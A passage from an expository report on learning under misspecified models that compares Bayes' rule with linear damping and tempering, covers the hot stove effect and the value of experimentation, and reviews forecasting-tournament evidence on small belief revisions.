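when the outcomes come from the true process. This is also the extra penalty per observation for forecasting with the hypothesis instead of the truth, if the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a learner thinks a coin's probability of heads is either 3/4 or 1/4, when it is actually 2/3. The value 3/4 has the smaller divergence from the truth (0.017 nats, compared with 0.384 for 1/4), so a Bayesian learner ends up certain of it. Each head triples the odds in favour of 3/4, and each tail divides them by three. A typical run of 99 tosses has 66 heads and 33 tails, which multiplies the odds by 3³³, or more than five quadrillion. The learner keeps predicting 0.75 instead of 0.667, and further tosses only make it more certain.

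Berk also found that a learner's belief may never settle if several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. If the coin is fair but the learner considers only a 3/4 or 1/4 chance of heads, both hypotheses are equally wrong, and the learner's odds between them depend only on the surplus of heads over tails. After 100 tosses, a learner that starts with even odds has a 62% chance of being more than 99% sure of one of them. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the concentration result to much richer models.

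The buyer who assumes there are only two kinds of supplier, good and ordinary, will end up certain that a supplier is good if its true on-time rate is above about 66%, and ordinary if the rate is lower. Suppose the buyer's existing supplier is on time 75% of the time, and a new supplier's true rate is 70%. The buyer will switch, expecting the new supplier to be on time 80% of the time, and will get five fewer on-time deliveries per hundred orders than before. No further data from the new supplier will correct the mistake.

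### How linear damping finds the best mixture

In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, Bervoets, Faure and Renou consider a learner that applies linear damping after every observation, with a weight γ that falls over time. They prove that its forecasts converge to the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions that has the smallest divergence from the truth.

In the coin example, a mixture with weight w on the 3/4 hypothesis predicts heads with probability 1/4 + w/2. The damped learner settles at a weight of 5/6, so it predicts heads with probability 2/3, the coin's true probability. From then on it gains about 0.017 nats per toss over the Bayesian, so it typically assigns the next 100 tosses about 5.7 times the probability the Bayesian does.

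The weights must meet two conditions:

1. The sum of all the γₙ is infinite. If the weights fell as fast as 1/n², the learner would stop moving before it had reached the best mixture.
2. For every positive c, the sum of e^(−c/γₙ) is finite. This forces the weights towards zero fast enough for random swings to die out.

Weights of 1/n, 1/√n and 1/(log n)² all qualify. A constant weight fails the second condition, and so does 1/log n, which falls slightly too slowly.

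The proof starts by splitting each change in belief into a predictable part and a random part:

change = γ × (average Bayesian update − old belief) + γ × (actual Bayesian update − average Bayesian update)

The average is over the outcomes that the true process generates. As γ shrinks, the random parts of the updates cancel out and the belief follows the predictable part. In the coin example, a Bayesian update would move a belief of 0.5 in the 3/4 hypothesis to 0.583 on average, so the learner's belief drifts upwards. It would move a belief of 0.95 to 0.943 on average, so the belief drifts downwards. At 5/6, a head would raise the Bayesian belief to 0.9375 and a tail would lower it to 0.625, but heads are twice as common, so the average change is zero.

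Bervoets and colleagues show that this drift always improves the expected log score of the learner's forecast. The drift is also zero at some bad beliefs, such as certainty in the 3/4 hypothesis, and most of the proof shows that the learner cannot settle there. Near any such belief, at least one neglected hypothesis predicts better on average than the current mixture, so its share grows.

Finding the best mixture has the same form as an investment problem that John Kelly studied in 1956. An investor who wants the fastest long-run growth splits money between assets, and the optimal shares solve the same equation as the learner's final beliefs. In effect, the damped learner diversifies across hypotheses, while the Bayesian puts all its belief on the one with the best record.

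Statisticians already used the same updating rule under the name "predictive recursion". Martin (2011) proved in *Convergence rate for predictive recursion estimation of finite mixtures* that it converges to the best mixture when there are finitely many hypotheses and no two mixtures make the same predictions. Bervoets and colleagues do not need the last condition. Their result also holds when the Bayesian update is calculated with errors, as long as the errors average zero. They suggest using the rule to test the model, because a belief that never approaches certainty in any single hypothesis is a sign that all of them are wrong.

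### Which models leave room for a gain

Mixing helps only if the best mixture predicts better than any single hypothesis. Massari points out that this never happens when the set of hypotheses already contains all its own mixtures. The buyer with a Beta prior has such a set when forecasting single deliveries, because every success rate between 0 and 1 is already a hypothesis and averaging two rates gives another rate.

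When outcomes are correlated, a learner who wrongly assumes independence can predict better by spreading belief over several rates than by settling on one. Suppose a supplier makes three deliveries a week, and all three are on time in half of all weeks and late in the other half. The buyer assumes independent deliveries at a fixed rate, considers every on-time rate from 5% to 95% in steps of five points, and updates once a week. A Bayesian buyer settles on 50%, which implies a probability of 1/8 that all three deliveries in a week are on time. With the best mixture, half the weight on 95% and half on 5%, that probability is 0.43, closer to the true figure of 0.5. Bervoets and colleagues have a similar example about someone who wrongly treats diet and sleep as unrelated.

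This is close to the case of the supplier whose first three deliveries all went out in one quiet week. But the buyer would need many weeks of records to learn that punctual deliveries come in clusters.

### Constant weights and tempering

The table shows the factor by which each rule multiplies the learner's small remaining belief in the 1/4 hypothesis when the learner is almost certain of the 3/4 hypothesis. This factor determines whether that belief tends to recover.

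| Rule | After a head | After a tail | Two heads and a tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.333 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Linear damping, γ = 0.5 | 0.667 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Linear damping, γ = 0.1 | 0.933 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| Tempering, η = 0.5 | 0.577 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| Tempering, η = 0.1 | 0.896 | 1.12 | 0.90 |

In this example, the learner avoids becoming certain only if γ is below about 0.35. At γ = 0.1, the remaining belief tends to grow back. At γ = 0.5, which halves every update, it shrinks, and the learner reaches the same final belief as the Bayesian. Mild linear damping can therefore slow learning without improving the final forecast.

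With a constant weight below that threshold, the belief keeps fluctuating around the best mixture. With γ = 0.1, the coin forecast typically strays from 2/3 by about 0.04, small enough to keep most of the gain over Bayes' rule. Bervoets and colleagues prove that as the constant weight gets smaller, the learner spends nearly all its time close to the best mixture. When γ is above one, the learner over-reacts and its beliefs can swing wildly. Bervoets and colleagues see little hope of a general result for this case.

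Tempering with any fixed exponent leads to the same hypothesis as Bayes' rule, but more slowly, because it doesn't change the direction in which the log odds move. McLatchie and colleagues note that tempering therefore cannot repair a misspecified model's forecasts once the belief has concentrated. Grünwald and van Ommen obtained their improvements with SafeBayes in samples where the belief had not yet concentrated.

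The two methods also differ when an outcome occurs that a hypothesis had given zero probability. Tempering rules the hypothesis out permanently, as Bayes' rule does, while linear damping leaves it with 1 − γ of its previous weight. Rabin's believer in the law of small numbers, who wrongly rules out skill after two bad years drawn from the same urn, would therefore recover under linear damping but not under tempering.

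### Better forecasts and worse beliefs about the state

A learner may care about the hypothesis itself rather than the next observation. Suppose a supplier is reliable, and an auditor gives reliable suppliers a high score two times in three. The buyer has the scale backwards and thinks reliable suppliers get high scores one time in ten and unreliable ones nine times in ten. Under Bayes' rule, the buyer's belief that the supplier is reliable approaches zero. Under linear damping with falling weights, it approaches 7/24, or about 0.29, because at that belief the buyer expects high scores two times in three.

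Now suppose the buyer reads the scale in the right direction but exaggerates the difference between suppliers, expecting high scores nine times in ten from reliable ones and one time in ten from unreliable ones. Under Bayes' rule, the buyer correctly becomes certain that the supplier is reliable. With damping, the buyer's probability that the supplier is reliable stops at 17/24, or about 0.71. The damped buyer forecasts the auditor's scores better in both cases, but learns less about the supplier in the second. In general, damping brings the buyer's belief closer to the true state only if Bayes' rule would have failed to reach it.

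How damping affects payoffs depends on the decision. In an even bet on whether the supplier is reliable, damping changes nothing in the long run, because 0.29 is still below one half and 0.71 is still above it. The buyer in the previous section, however, needed odds above 10 to 1 to sign a contract. At 0.71 the odds are only 2.4 to 1, so that buyer would never sign with a good supplier that a Bayesian with the same wrong model would accept.

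### Discounts that depend on the news

So far, every outcome has had the same weight. Suppose the learner in the coin example instead gives heads two-thirds of the basic weight and tails one half. Bervoets and colleagues show that it then learns as if the probability of heads were 8/11, or 0.727. This is higher than the correct 0.667 but still closer to it than the Bayesian's 0.75. If the relative weights are 3/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails, the apparent probability rises to 6/7, and the learner becomes certain of the 3/4 hypothesis and loses the whole benefit of damping.

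Confirmation bias is more harmful. Suppose the learner gives news a relative weight of 3/4 when it supports the hypothesis the learner currently favours, and 1/4 when it contradicts it. The learner's belief in the 3/4 hypothesis can then settle at either 1 or 0.3. At 0.3, the learner gives heads a probability of only 0.40, although the coin lands heads two times in three. An early run of tails can bring the belief to 0.3, and the learner then gives too little weight to later heads to correct it.

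### What better forecasts are worth in a market

Massari shows that a Bayesian trader never takes all the wealth of an equally patient trader who damps updates linearly, even when both have the wrong model. The result assumes that the two start with the same finite set of hypotheses and that the damped trader's weight is constant. If both also have logarithmic utility and equal starting wealth, the ratio of their consumption always equals the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the events so far, so the trader with better forecasts becomes wealthier.

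The damped trader survives because its forecasts can never fall too far behind. The probability that it gave to any sequence of events is at least

(smallest prior probability)^(1/γ)

times the probability that the Bayesian gave to it. With two equally likely hypotheses, the damped trader's consumption stays above a quarter of the Bayesian's if γ is 0.5. If γ is 0.1, the guaranteed minimum is only 1/1,024, so a trader protected from ruin in this sense could still become very poor.

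The damped trader takes all the Bayesian's wealth in the long run if three conditions hold:

- The set of hypotheses has gaps, so that for some frequencies of events a mixture predicts better than any single hypothesis.
- The actual long-run frequencies fall into such a gap.
- The weight γ is below a threshold that depends on the hypotheses and those frequencies.

In Massari's example, one hypothesis gives an event a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.7, while the true probability is 0.5. The Bayesian settles on 0.4. A damped trader beats the Bayesian if γ is below 2/3, so one with γ = 0.2 wins. But the Bayesian's forecasts are only 0.020 nats per period worse than the true probability. Even a damped trader with perfect forecasts would need about 34 periods to double its wealth relative to the Bayesian's.

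The Bayesian could instead add the missing hypotheses, but Massari replies that a larger set takes longer to learn from. If one of the two original hypotheses is true, a damped trader who considers only those two eventually drives a Bayesian who considers every mixture of them out of the market. He also notes that a Bayesian who is certain of the model has no reason to extend it. However, a buyer who suspects that suppliers come in more than two kinds lacks that certainty and can allow for more kinds.

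### When traders choose how much to under-react

In *Strategically biased learning in market interactions*, Bottazzi and Giachini (2022) let two traders choose their updating rules before trading. The traders' hypotheses give an event a probability of 0.3 or 0.8. Each trader picks a weight of 1 (Bayes' rule), 0.5 or 0.1 for the Bayesian update. The table shows the utility a trader expects from trading, given both traders' choices.

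| Own weight | Other trader's weight is 1 | Other trader's weight is 0.5 | Other trader's weight is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.177 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.076 |
| 0.1 | 0.171 | 0.087 | 0 |

A trader does best to under-react strongly if the other trader is Bayesian, and to use Bayes' rule if the other under-reacts strongly. In every equilibrium where neither trader randomises, one therefore chooses a weight of 0.1 and the other stays Bayesian. If the traders randomise, each chooses Bayes' rule with a probability of about 51% and the weight of 0.1 otherwise.

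Each trader calculates expected utility from its own beliefs, so these payoffs do not depend on the true process and are not evidence that under-reaction is accurate. When the traders disagree, each expects to gain because it thinks the other is selling good bets too cheaply. Two traders with identical rules never disagree, so they expect no gain from trade.

Bottazzi and Giachini then simulated what the traders would actually receive. Strong under-reaction lowered a trader's utility when the true probability was 0.35 or 0.75, because the trader forecast badly for a long time before its beliefs caught up. Strong under-reaction raised utility when the true probability was 0.5, which is close to the 0.55 that both traders predicted before seeing any data.

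### What this implies for a streak of three

The advantage of linear damping can take a very long time to appear. Martin shows that the error can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n if the weights fall slightly more slowly than 1/n and the best mixture includes every hypothesis. He leaves open what happens with weights of exactly 1/n. With those weights, the remaining error in the coin example eventually shrinks only in proportion to n^(−5/32), so reducing it to a tenth takes about 2.5 million times as many tosses. A learner that starts from even odds, uses a weight of 1/(n+1) on the nth toss and always moves by the average amount predicts 0.61 after 100 tosses and 0.64 after 10,000.

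Some guarantees do hold for short records. Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), in *Soft-Bayes*, analyse linear damping with a constant weight and make no assumption about where the data come from. They prove that the learner's total log penalty exceeds that of any single hypothesis by at most

(1/γ) × ln(1/prior probability of that hypothesis)

With even odds and γ = 0.1, this allows an excess of 6.9 nats. A learner that always gave heads a probability of one half would lose only 2.1 nats over three tosses, so the guarantee is useless for a streak of three. Orseau and colleagues also bound the loss relative to the best mixture, for a learner that sets its weight to suit the length of the record. In the coin example, that bound guarantees an average advantage over Bayes' rule only after about 18,500 tosses, though the real advantage can come much sooner.

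The table shows the average extra penalty, in nats, on the fourth toss after a record of three, compared with a forecaster who knows the true rate. Each learner starts with even odds on rates of 3/4 and 1/4, and the damped learner uses weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

| True rate of heads | No updating | Bayes' rule | Linear damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.131 | 0.064 | 0.085 |
| 2/3 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
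| 1/2 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.011 |

When the true rate is 2/3, damping improves the learner's forecasts on average because it keeps them closer to the starting forecast of 0.5, which is not far from the truth. After three heads in a row, the damped learner predicts 0.62, while the Bayesian predicts 0.73. The improvement does not come from finding the best mixture, and the same damping makes the forecasts worse when the true rate is 3/4.

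The long-run difference between linear damping and tempering also hardly matters here. After three heads, a learner with γ = 0.5 predicts 0.65 and one with η = 0.5 predicts 0.67. For a buyer judging three deliveries, the starting forecast and the amount of damping matter much more than the choice of method.

All these results also assume that the learner keeps receiving data whatever it does. A buyer who drops a supplier after three late deliveries sees no more of its deliveries, so a wrong belief about that supplier can last even if the buyer's updating rule would eventually have corrected it with more data. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) reviews the theory of cases in which the learner's actions determine what it observes.

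## When conservatism lowers payoffs

Damping can lower payoffs when suppliers change, because a learner that reacts slowly keeps acting on old information. It can also lower payoffs when the buyer's own orders determine which deliveries it sees.

### When the world changes

Suppose a supplier's typical delivery time drifts between orders by a random amount with variance W, and individual deliveries vary around it with variance V. After each delivery, the buyer moves their estimate of the typical time a fraction α of the way towards the new delivery time.

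Let P be the average squared error of the estimate just before a delivery. The update leaves (1 − α)²P of the old error and lets in α²V of noise, and the drift before the next order adds W. In the long run P is the same before every delivery, so P = (1 − α)²P + α²V + W, which gives

P = (α²V + W) / (α(2 − α))

A large step lets in too much noise, and a small one leaves the estimate too far behind. The error is smallest when

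α² / (1 − α) = W / V

The best step therefore rises with the ratio of drift to noise. When the ratio is small, the best step is roughly the square root of the ratio. In the table, deliveries vary around the typical time with a standard deviation of 10 hours, and errors are the square root of P, in hours.

| Standard deviation of the drift per order | Best step | Error with the best step | Error with a step of 0.1 | Error with a step of 0.6 |
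|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| 3 hours | 0.26 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 10 hours | 0.62 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 12.7 |

A buyer with a step of 0.6 badly over-reacts to the steadiest supplier, but that step is almost exactly right for the least steady one. Reducing it to 0.1 would halve the error for the steadiest supplier and nearly double it for the least steady.

Drift also keeps the right weight on recent results from shrinking towards zero as a record grows, so a buyer should still update on a streak that follows a long record.

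### Whether people notice how fast the world changes

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested whether people adjust their reactions to suit the rate of change and the quality of the evidence. A computer drew balls from a mostly red urn, but before any draw it could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Forty people at the University of Chicago watched rounds of ten balls and, after each ball, stated the probability that the switch had happened. They knew the chance of a switch before each draw, which ranged from 2% to 20%, and the mixtures in the urns, which ranged from 60–40 to 90–10.

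If the first ball is blue, the correct probability of a switch is 69% in the most unstable setting with the most informative balls, and 3% in the most stable setting with the least informative balls. Based on Massey and Wu's fitted model, people appear to have treated a 20% chance of a switch as about 10%, and a 2% chance as about 3.4%. They also appear to have treated a likelihood ratio of 9 as about 5.5, much like the card players who under-reacted to strong signals, and a ratio of 1.5 as about 2.1. Someone who reasoned with these values would answer 38% in the first setting and 7% in the second. Halving both answers would bring the 7% close to the correct 3%, but would cut the 38% to 19%, even further below the correct 69%.

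Massey and Wu call this "system neglect", meaning that people respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it. The theory predicts that people lean more toward over-reaction in stable, noisy settings than in others, though they may still under-react there. In this experiment, people under-reacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 settings. In the most unstable and precise setting, the typical change was 12 percentage points when it should have been 23. In the most stable and noisy one, it was 2 points when it should have been 6, a smaller shortfall in points but a larger one in proportion.

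Two further experiments give clearer evidence. In one, Massey and Wu chose sequences whose correct final answer was always near 40%, 50% or 60%, so random errors could go in either direction. The 32 students tended to answer too high in stable, noisy settings and too low in unstable, precise ones.

In the other, 50 students earned nine cents each time they correctly predicted the colour of the next ball. A Bayesian would predict blue as soon as the probability that the balls were coming from the blue urn passed 50%. In the most stable and noisy setting, students first predicted blue when that probability averaged 11%. In the most unstable and precise setting, they waited until it averaged 90%. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for a Bayesian. Advice to react less would have helped them in the first setting and cost them money in the second.

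Practice does not reliably solve the problem. Li, Massey and Wu (2013) found in *Learning to detect change* that average performance improved with experience, but that people learned virtually nothing in some of the 12 environments.

### When a bad start ends the evidence

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described a bias they named the hot stove effect. A learner that underestimates an option drops it, sees no more of its results and never corrects the mistake, whereas one that overestimates an option keeps using it and finds out the truth.

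Two periods are enough to produce the bias. For example, a buyer orders once from a new supplier and orders again only if the first delivery is punctual. The supplier is punctual half the time.

| Results | Probability | Observed share of punctual deliveries | Estimate from the Beta(5,5) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late, then no second order | 0.50 | 0 | 0.455 |
| Punctual, then late | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
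| Punctual, then punctual | 0.25 | 1 | 0.583 |

The observed share averages 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5 and the buyer records every delivery correctly. If the buyer always placed two orders, the average would be 0.5.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that beliefs about an option can be biased downward even if the learner doesn't drop it completely, but only samples it less after a bad start. For example, a firm might hire fewer graduates from a university whose first recruits disappointed. In his numerical example, payoffs are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The average of all the samples has an expected value of −0.14 and is negative 59% of the time.

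The bias arises because later samples dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more payoffs from the same source bring the expected overall average down to 2/12, or 0.17. If they average −1, one more payoff brings it up only to −2/3. In general, the bias equals the covariance between the first average and its weight in the final average. This covariance is negative whenever better starts lead to larger samples, and positive if worse starts do. Denrell proves a similar result for learners that give recent payoffs more weight. For simple averages, the bias disappears as samples accumulate.

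Bayesian learners with the right prior avoid the bias on average, but most still end up with beliefs that are too low. Denrell shows that when payoffs and the prior are both normal and better starts lead to larger samples, more than half of these learners finish with beliefs below the prior average. With the same sampling rule and a prior variance of one, the share is 53% when the noise has a variance of one and 58% when it has a variance of five. Low beliefs are more common than high ones but less extreme, because they rest on less data, so the two balance exactly.

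The table's last column shows the same pattern for suppliers drawn from the Beta(5,5) distribution. Half of all buyers finish with an estimate of 0.455, below the average supplier, and only 27% finish above it, at 0.583. The other 23% finish at exactly 0.5, which is also the average of all the estimates.

### Damping all results or only the good ones

Denrell and March note that slower adaptation reduces the bias. A slow learner needs more bad luck before it drops a good option, so it is more likely to see the results that would correct its first impression. Discounting only good results increases the bias.

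Suppose a known supplier is punctual 40% of the time and a new one's true rate is 50%. The buyer starts with an estimate of 50% for the new supplier, moves it by a fixed step after every delivery, and drops that supplier for good if the estimate falls below 40%.

| Step after a success | Step after a failure | Chance of dropping the better supplier within five deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 72% |
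| 0.1 | 0.3 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 22% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 31% |

Cutting both steps from 0.3 to 0.1 prevents most of the mistakes, while cutting only the step after a success causes more of them. The estimate of the buyer in the last row also tends towards one third, so that buyer will eventually drop the better supplier even without unusual luck.

The simulations in *Cautious Exploitation* support slow learning on a larger scale. A simulated organisation chose among 100 options for 100 periods, with success rates spread around 0.5. When it always chose the option with the highest estimate, it did best with a step of 0.1, the smallest in the study. It then earned about 21% less than it would have by always using the best option, while the fastest learners earned about 32% less. The slow learner typically tried only seven or eight options and was more likely to get stuck with a mediocre one.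 But once it found a very good option, it almost never abandoned it after a run of bad luck.

This advantage depends on noise. When one trial revealed an option's exact value, fast learning with moderate random experimentation did best. Change in the environment mattered less than the delivery-time example might suggest. The best step rose to 0.3 in a version with ten options, where shocks hit in about a third of periods and redrew roughly half of the success rates. But a step of 0.1 lowered payoffs by only about one percentage point compared with the best step.

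People also appear to escape the hot stove effect in some changing environments. The effect should lead people to avoid risky options, because these produce more early disappointments. *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, by Biele, Erev and Ert, reports two experiments with payoffs that changed over time, in which the typical participant did not become risk averse. This may be because people return to an option that disappointed them if they think it may have improved.

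### What a trial is worth when many more will follow

In the running example, three successes in three trials do not justify a switch if the buyer makes a single final choice, because the new supplier's expected rate of punctual delivery is 0.615, against 0.65 for the known supplier. A switch can be justified if the buyer has more orders to place. One more order from the new supplier yields 0.035 fewer punctual deliveries on average, but the buyer can then return to the known supplier if it goes badly or keep using the new one if it goes well. Working backwards from the last order shows that the buyer should continue with the new supplier if at least seven orders remain.

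The estimate is still 0.615. The buyer chooses the option with the lower estimate to learn from the next delivery, so an accurate belief alone is not enough to make the best choice.

A supplier with no record can be worth trying for the same reason, even though its estimate is only 0.5. Here is a simple rule, not the best possible one:

1. Place up to three orders and drop the supplier at the first late delivery.
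2. If all three are punctual, place seventeen more.
3. Keep the supplier if at least 15 of the 20 deliveries were punctual, which puts the benchmark estimate above 0.65.

Testing one supplier this way results in 0.31 fewer punctual deliveries on average. About 6% of suppliers pass, and those that do are punctual 71% of the time.

With only one untried supplier available, the rule breaks even at about a hundred orders and gains 3.5 punctual deliveries over a thousand. With plenty of untried suppliers, the buyer can repeat the rule until one passes, which takes about 16 suppliers and 73 orders on average. Over a thousand orders, the buyer would get about 53 more punctual deliveries this way than by staying with the known supplier.

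Now suppose the buyer runs the same tests but moves every estimate halfway to 0.5 before the final comparison. A supplier with 19 punctual deliveries in 20 would only tie with the known one, so the buyer would accept only a supplier with 20 out of 20. About one new supplier in 940 achieves that. The buyer would run test after test and reject nearly every good supplier it found. Across a thousand orders, it would get roughly 40 fewer punctual deliveries than if it had never tested anyone.

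Pessimism has a similar drawback. It can protect a learner that must work from fixed records, but a pessimistic learner that can run new trials would never try an option it hadn't already tried.

Over-reaction can also make a learner stop testing options too early. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to choose repeatedly among five options with unknown payoffs. One version learned to imitate a standard rule that gives little-tried options a bonus, and its average payoff over the first 50 choices rose from 0.55 before training to 0.92. But in five of 64 test runs, it never chose the best option again after those 50 choices, which never happened with the untrained model. In its written reasoning, it usually used a changed formula in which the bonus no longer grew while an option went unused, so one bad start could permanently end the testing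 of that option. Five runs are too few to measure this risk precisely, and the average payoff does not reveal it.

### Overconfident and underconfident experimenters

A learner's opinion of its own ability can also determine how much it experiments. In *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation*, Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2019) model people whose success depends on both their ability and their environment, such as a job or a team. After each result, a person can stay or move to a new environment picked at random.

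The success rates in this example are invented.

| | Good environment | Bad environment |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 80% | 50% |
| Low ability | 50% | 20% |

Someone who succeeds half the time cannot tell whether they are talented and in a bad environment or less talented and in a good one.

An overconfident person with low ability will blame the environment for a 50% success rate and move on. The results elsewhere disappoint too, and after enough moves the person can no longer plausibly blame the environment. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq prove that such a person eventually settles in a good environment and gets the highest success rate available to them, here 50%. Overconfidence causes some unnecessary moves, but the loss is temporary.

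An underconfident person with high ability may never learn that they are talented. In a bad environment they also succeed half the time, but they attribute this to the environment and stay. They could have succeeded 80% of the time elsewhere, but they can't learn this from anything they see where they are. With these numbers, a person who considers only the next result can get stuck if they entered the environment believing they had less than a 50% chance of being talented. More patient people can get stuck too, as can people who started out confident but had bad luck early on.

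Both people in the model apply Bayes' rule but start from a mistaken prior, so the model does not directly show what happens when someone updates less than the rule prescribes. It does show why errors in opposite directions can lower payoffs by very different amounts when beliefs determine what a person observes. An error that leads to more experiments tends to correct itself, while one that makes a person content with too little may not.

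The permanent trap also requires the two middle success rates to be exactly equal. If they differed even slightly, a person who stayed in one environment long enough would learn their ability. Whether overconfidence or underconfidence does more harm also depends on whether people can change environments. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq cite a study by Heidhues and others (2018) of people who stay in one environment and choose their actions there. In that setting, overconfidence does more harm under some assumptions.

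### When other people learn from the reaction

*The social value of overreaction to information* models a market in which over-reacting traders make prices more informative. Whether a little over-reaction raises or lowers welfare depends on two side effects of trading. Each trader ignores how a more informative price benefits the others, which tends to make even Bayesian traders react too little for the common good. Traders also ignore how their trades change the way the price moves with the asset's value, which tends to make them react too much.

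If the first effect is stronger, slight over-reaction raises total welfare, so damping it back to the Bayesian benchmark would lower it. If the second is stronger, slight under-reaction is better. Beyond some level, more over-reaction always lowers welfare, because the harm from errors in traders' own forecasts outweighs the market's gain from a more informative price.

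## Training and prompts that make people react less

An adviser can make a formula react less by changing one number, but making a person react less takes training or a change in what the person sees. Even if the person does react less, their forecasts may not improve. The largest body of evidence on this comes from a forecasting tournament.

### Small updates in a forecasting tournament

From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a research team, competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The team asked volunteers to estimate the probabilities of world events, such as a leader losing power by a certain date. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) covers 515 of these forecasters and 481 questions. The forecasters worked alone and could revise a probability at any time until the question closed, typically after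 about three months. They made an average of one revision per question, and the average revision was 20 percentage points.

The researchers used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. They measured people's habits on a random half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half.

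People who made smaller revisions were more accurate. An untrained forecaster with average habits, including an average revision of 20 points, had a predicted score of 0.36. That score improved to 0.33 with average revisions of 10 points and worsened to 0.39 with average revisions of 31 points. Revising more often helped about as much. The next table divides the forecasters at the median for each habit, which was 19 points for revision size and 1.6 forecasts per question for frequency.

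| Revisions | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

People who often re-entered their old forecast unchanged did slightly worse than others. When they did change a forecast, they were no more likely than others to make a small revision.

### Why small updates do not show that damping helps

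Someone whose first forecast is good has less to correct. Suppose two people forecast an event that doesn't happen. One knows such events are rare, so starts at 20% and ends at 10%. The other starts at 60% and also ends at 10%. The second person's revision was five times as large, but it was correct. Halving it would leave that person at 35% and worsen the final score from 0.02 to 0.245.

The tournament data fit this explanation. Forecasters whose revisions were one standard deviation (about 10 points) larger than average had first forecasts that were 0.12 standard deviations worse, but last forecasts that were only 0.04 worse. Forecasters who revised often, by contrast, had ordinary first forecasts and much better last ones.

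Atanasov and colleagues also tested damping more directly, by recalculating what people would have forecast if all their revisions had been up to 30% smaller or larger. One of their illustrations is a forecaster who goes from 25% to 45% and then to 9%. With revisions 30% smaller, the forecasts would have been 25%, 39% and 13.8%. With revisions 30% larger, they would have been 25%, 51% and 4.2%. Unless a forecast hits 0% or 100%, the last one is

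first forecast + k × (actual last forecast − first forecast)

where k is 0.7 for the smaller revisions and 1.3 for the larger ones.

Enlarging everyone's revisions by 20–30% improved the scores of last forecasts by about 0.3%, while shrinking them worsened the scores by up to 4%. By this measure, the average forecaster was not over-reacting and if anything revised slightly too little. About 65% of people would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones, while none of the tested changes would have helped the other 10%. People who made small revisions would have gained 0.7% from larger ones. The researchers tried to tailor the correction to each person's usual revision size, but the two were too weakly related for this to be useful.

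The belief-movement test described earlier, however, found that forecasts moved more than a Bayesian's should, with an average excess of 0.074 per question among people who made large revisions and only 0.006 among those who made small ones. Both results can be right, because rescaling tests whether people ended up far enough from where they started, while the movement test counts every swing along the way. The forecaster who went from 25% to 45% to 9% ended 16 points from the start but moved 56 points in total. People can move too much along the way and still end up too close to a poor first forecast. Uniform damping would reduce the swings, but it would also keep people closer to that first forecast.

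About three-quarters of the questions were about whether something would happen by a deadline and ended with no change. On these, people who made smaller revisions were clearly more accurate. On the rest, the relationship was about a third as strong and not statistically significant, although far fewer forecasters had answered enough of them to be included. Small revisions may therefore be a less reliable sign of skill where sudden changes are common.

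Small changes can even make a forecast worse. Atanasov and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Fildes and others in which experts adjusted a statistical model's supply-chain forecasts. Large adjustments improved accuracy, but small ones reduced it, perhaps because the experts made the small ones mainly to show that they were paying attention.

### An hour of training

At the start of each season, the tournament's organisers also randomly assigned about half of the participants to a training course of roughly an hour. It taught them to find comparable past cases and calculate base rates, to combine conflicting information and to update on new evidence. Training improved accuracy by about 8–10% in each of the four seasons.

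Atanasov explains in Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes* that the course taught people to average conflicting evidence instead of choosing a favourite, but did not tell them to make smaller updates. Suppose one poll puts a candidate two points behind and the next puts them four points ahead. Someone who believes only the latest poll moves by six points, while someone who averages the two moves by three. The course also taught people to ask how often the leader at the same stage of past elections went on to win, and to use that share as a starting point.

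Trained forecasters' revisions were 12% smaller on average. They also revised about 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that 29% of the effect of training on accuracy came from smaller revisions (95% confidence interval 9% to 55%). If that share applies to the full 8–10% gain in accuracy, smaller revisions account for two or three percentage points of it. The estimated share from more frequent revisions is 17%, but its confidence interval includes zero.

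Even the 29% may come from better first forecasts rather than from damping. The organisers assigned training at random, but not the size of people's revisions. If learning about base rates improved the first forecasts, it would have led to both smaller revisions and better scores, and the calculation would wrongly attribute that gain to the smaller revisions. The trained group could also have been somewhat keener than the untrained one, because trained people had to finish the course before they could take part and the study included only people who had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions.

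Atanasov and colleagues warn against concluding that people should simply be told to make small updates. Training in base rates is more like strengthening the prior, as discussed earlier, than like applying a fixed discount to news. They cite two election models that the website FiveThirtyEight published in 2016. The model that combined polls with stable information, such as economic indicators, moved less from day to day than the one that used only polls.

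### Drawing attention away from the latest value

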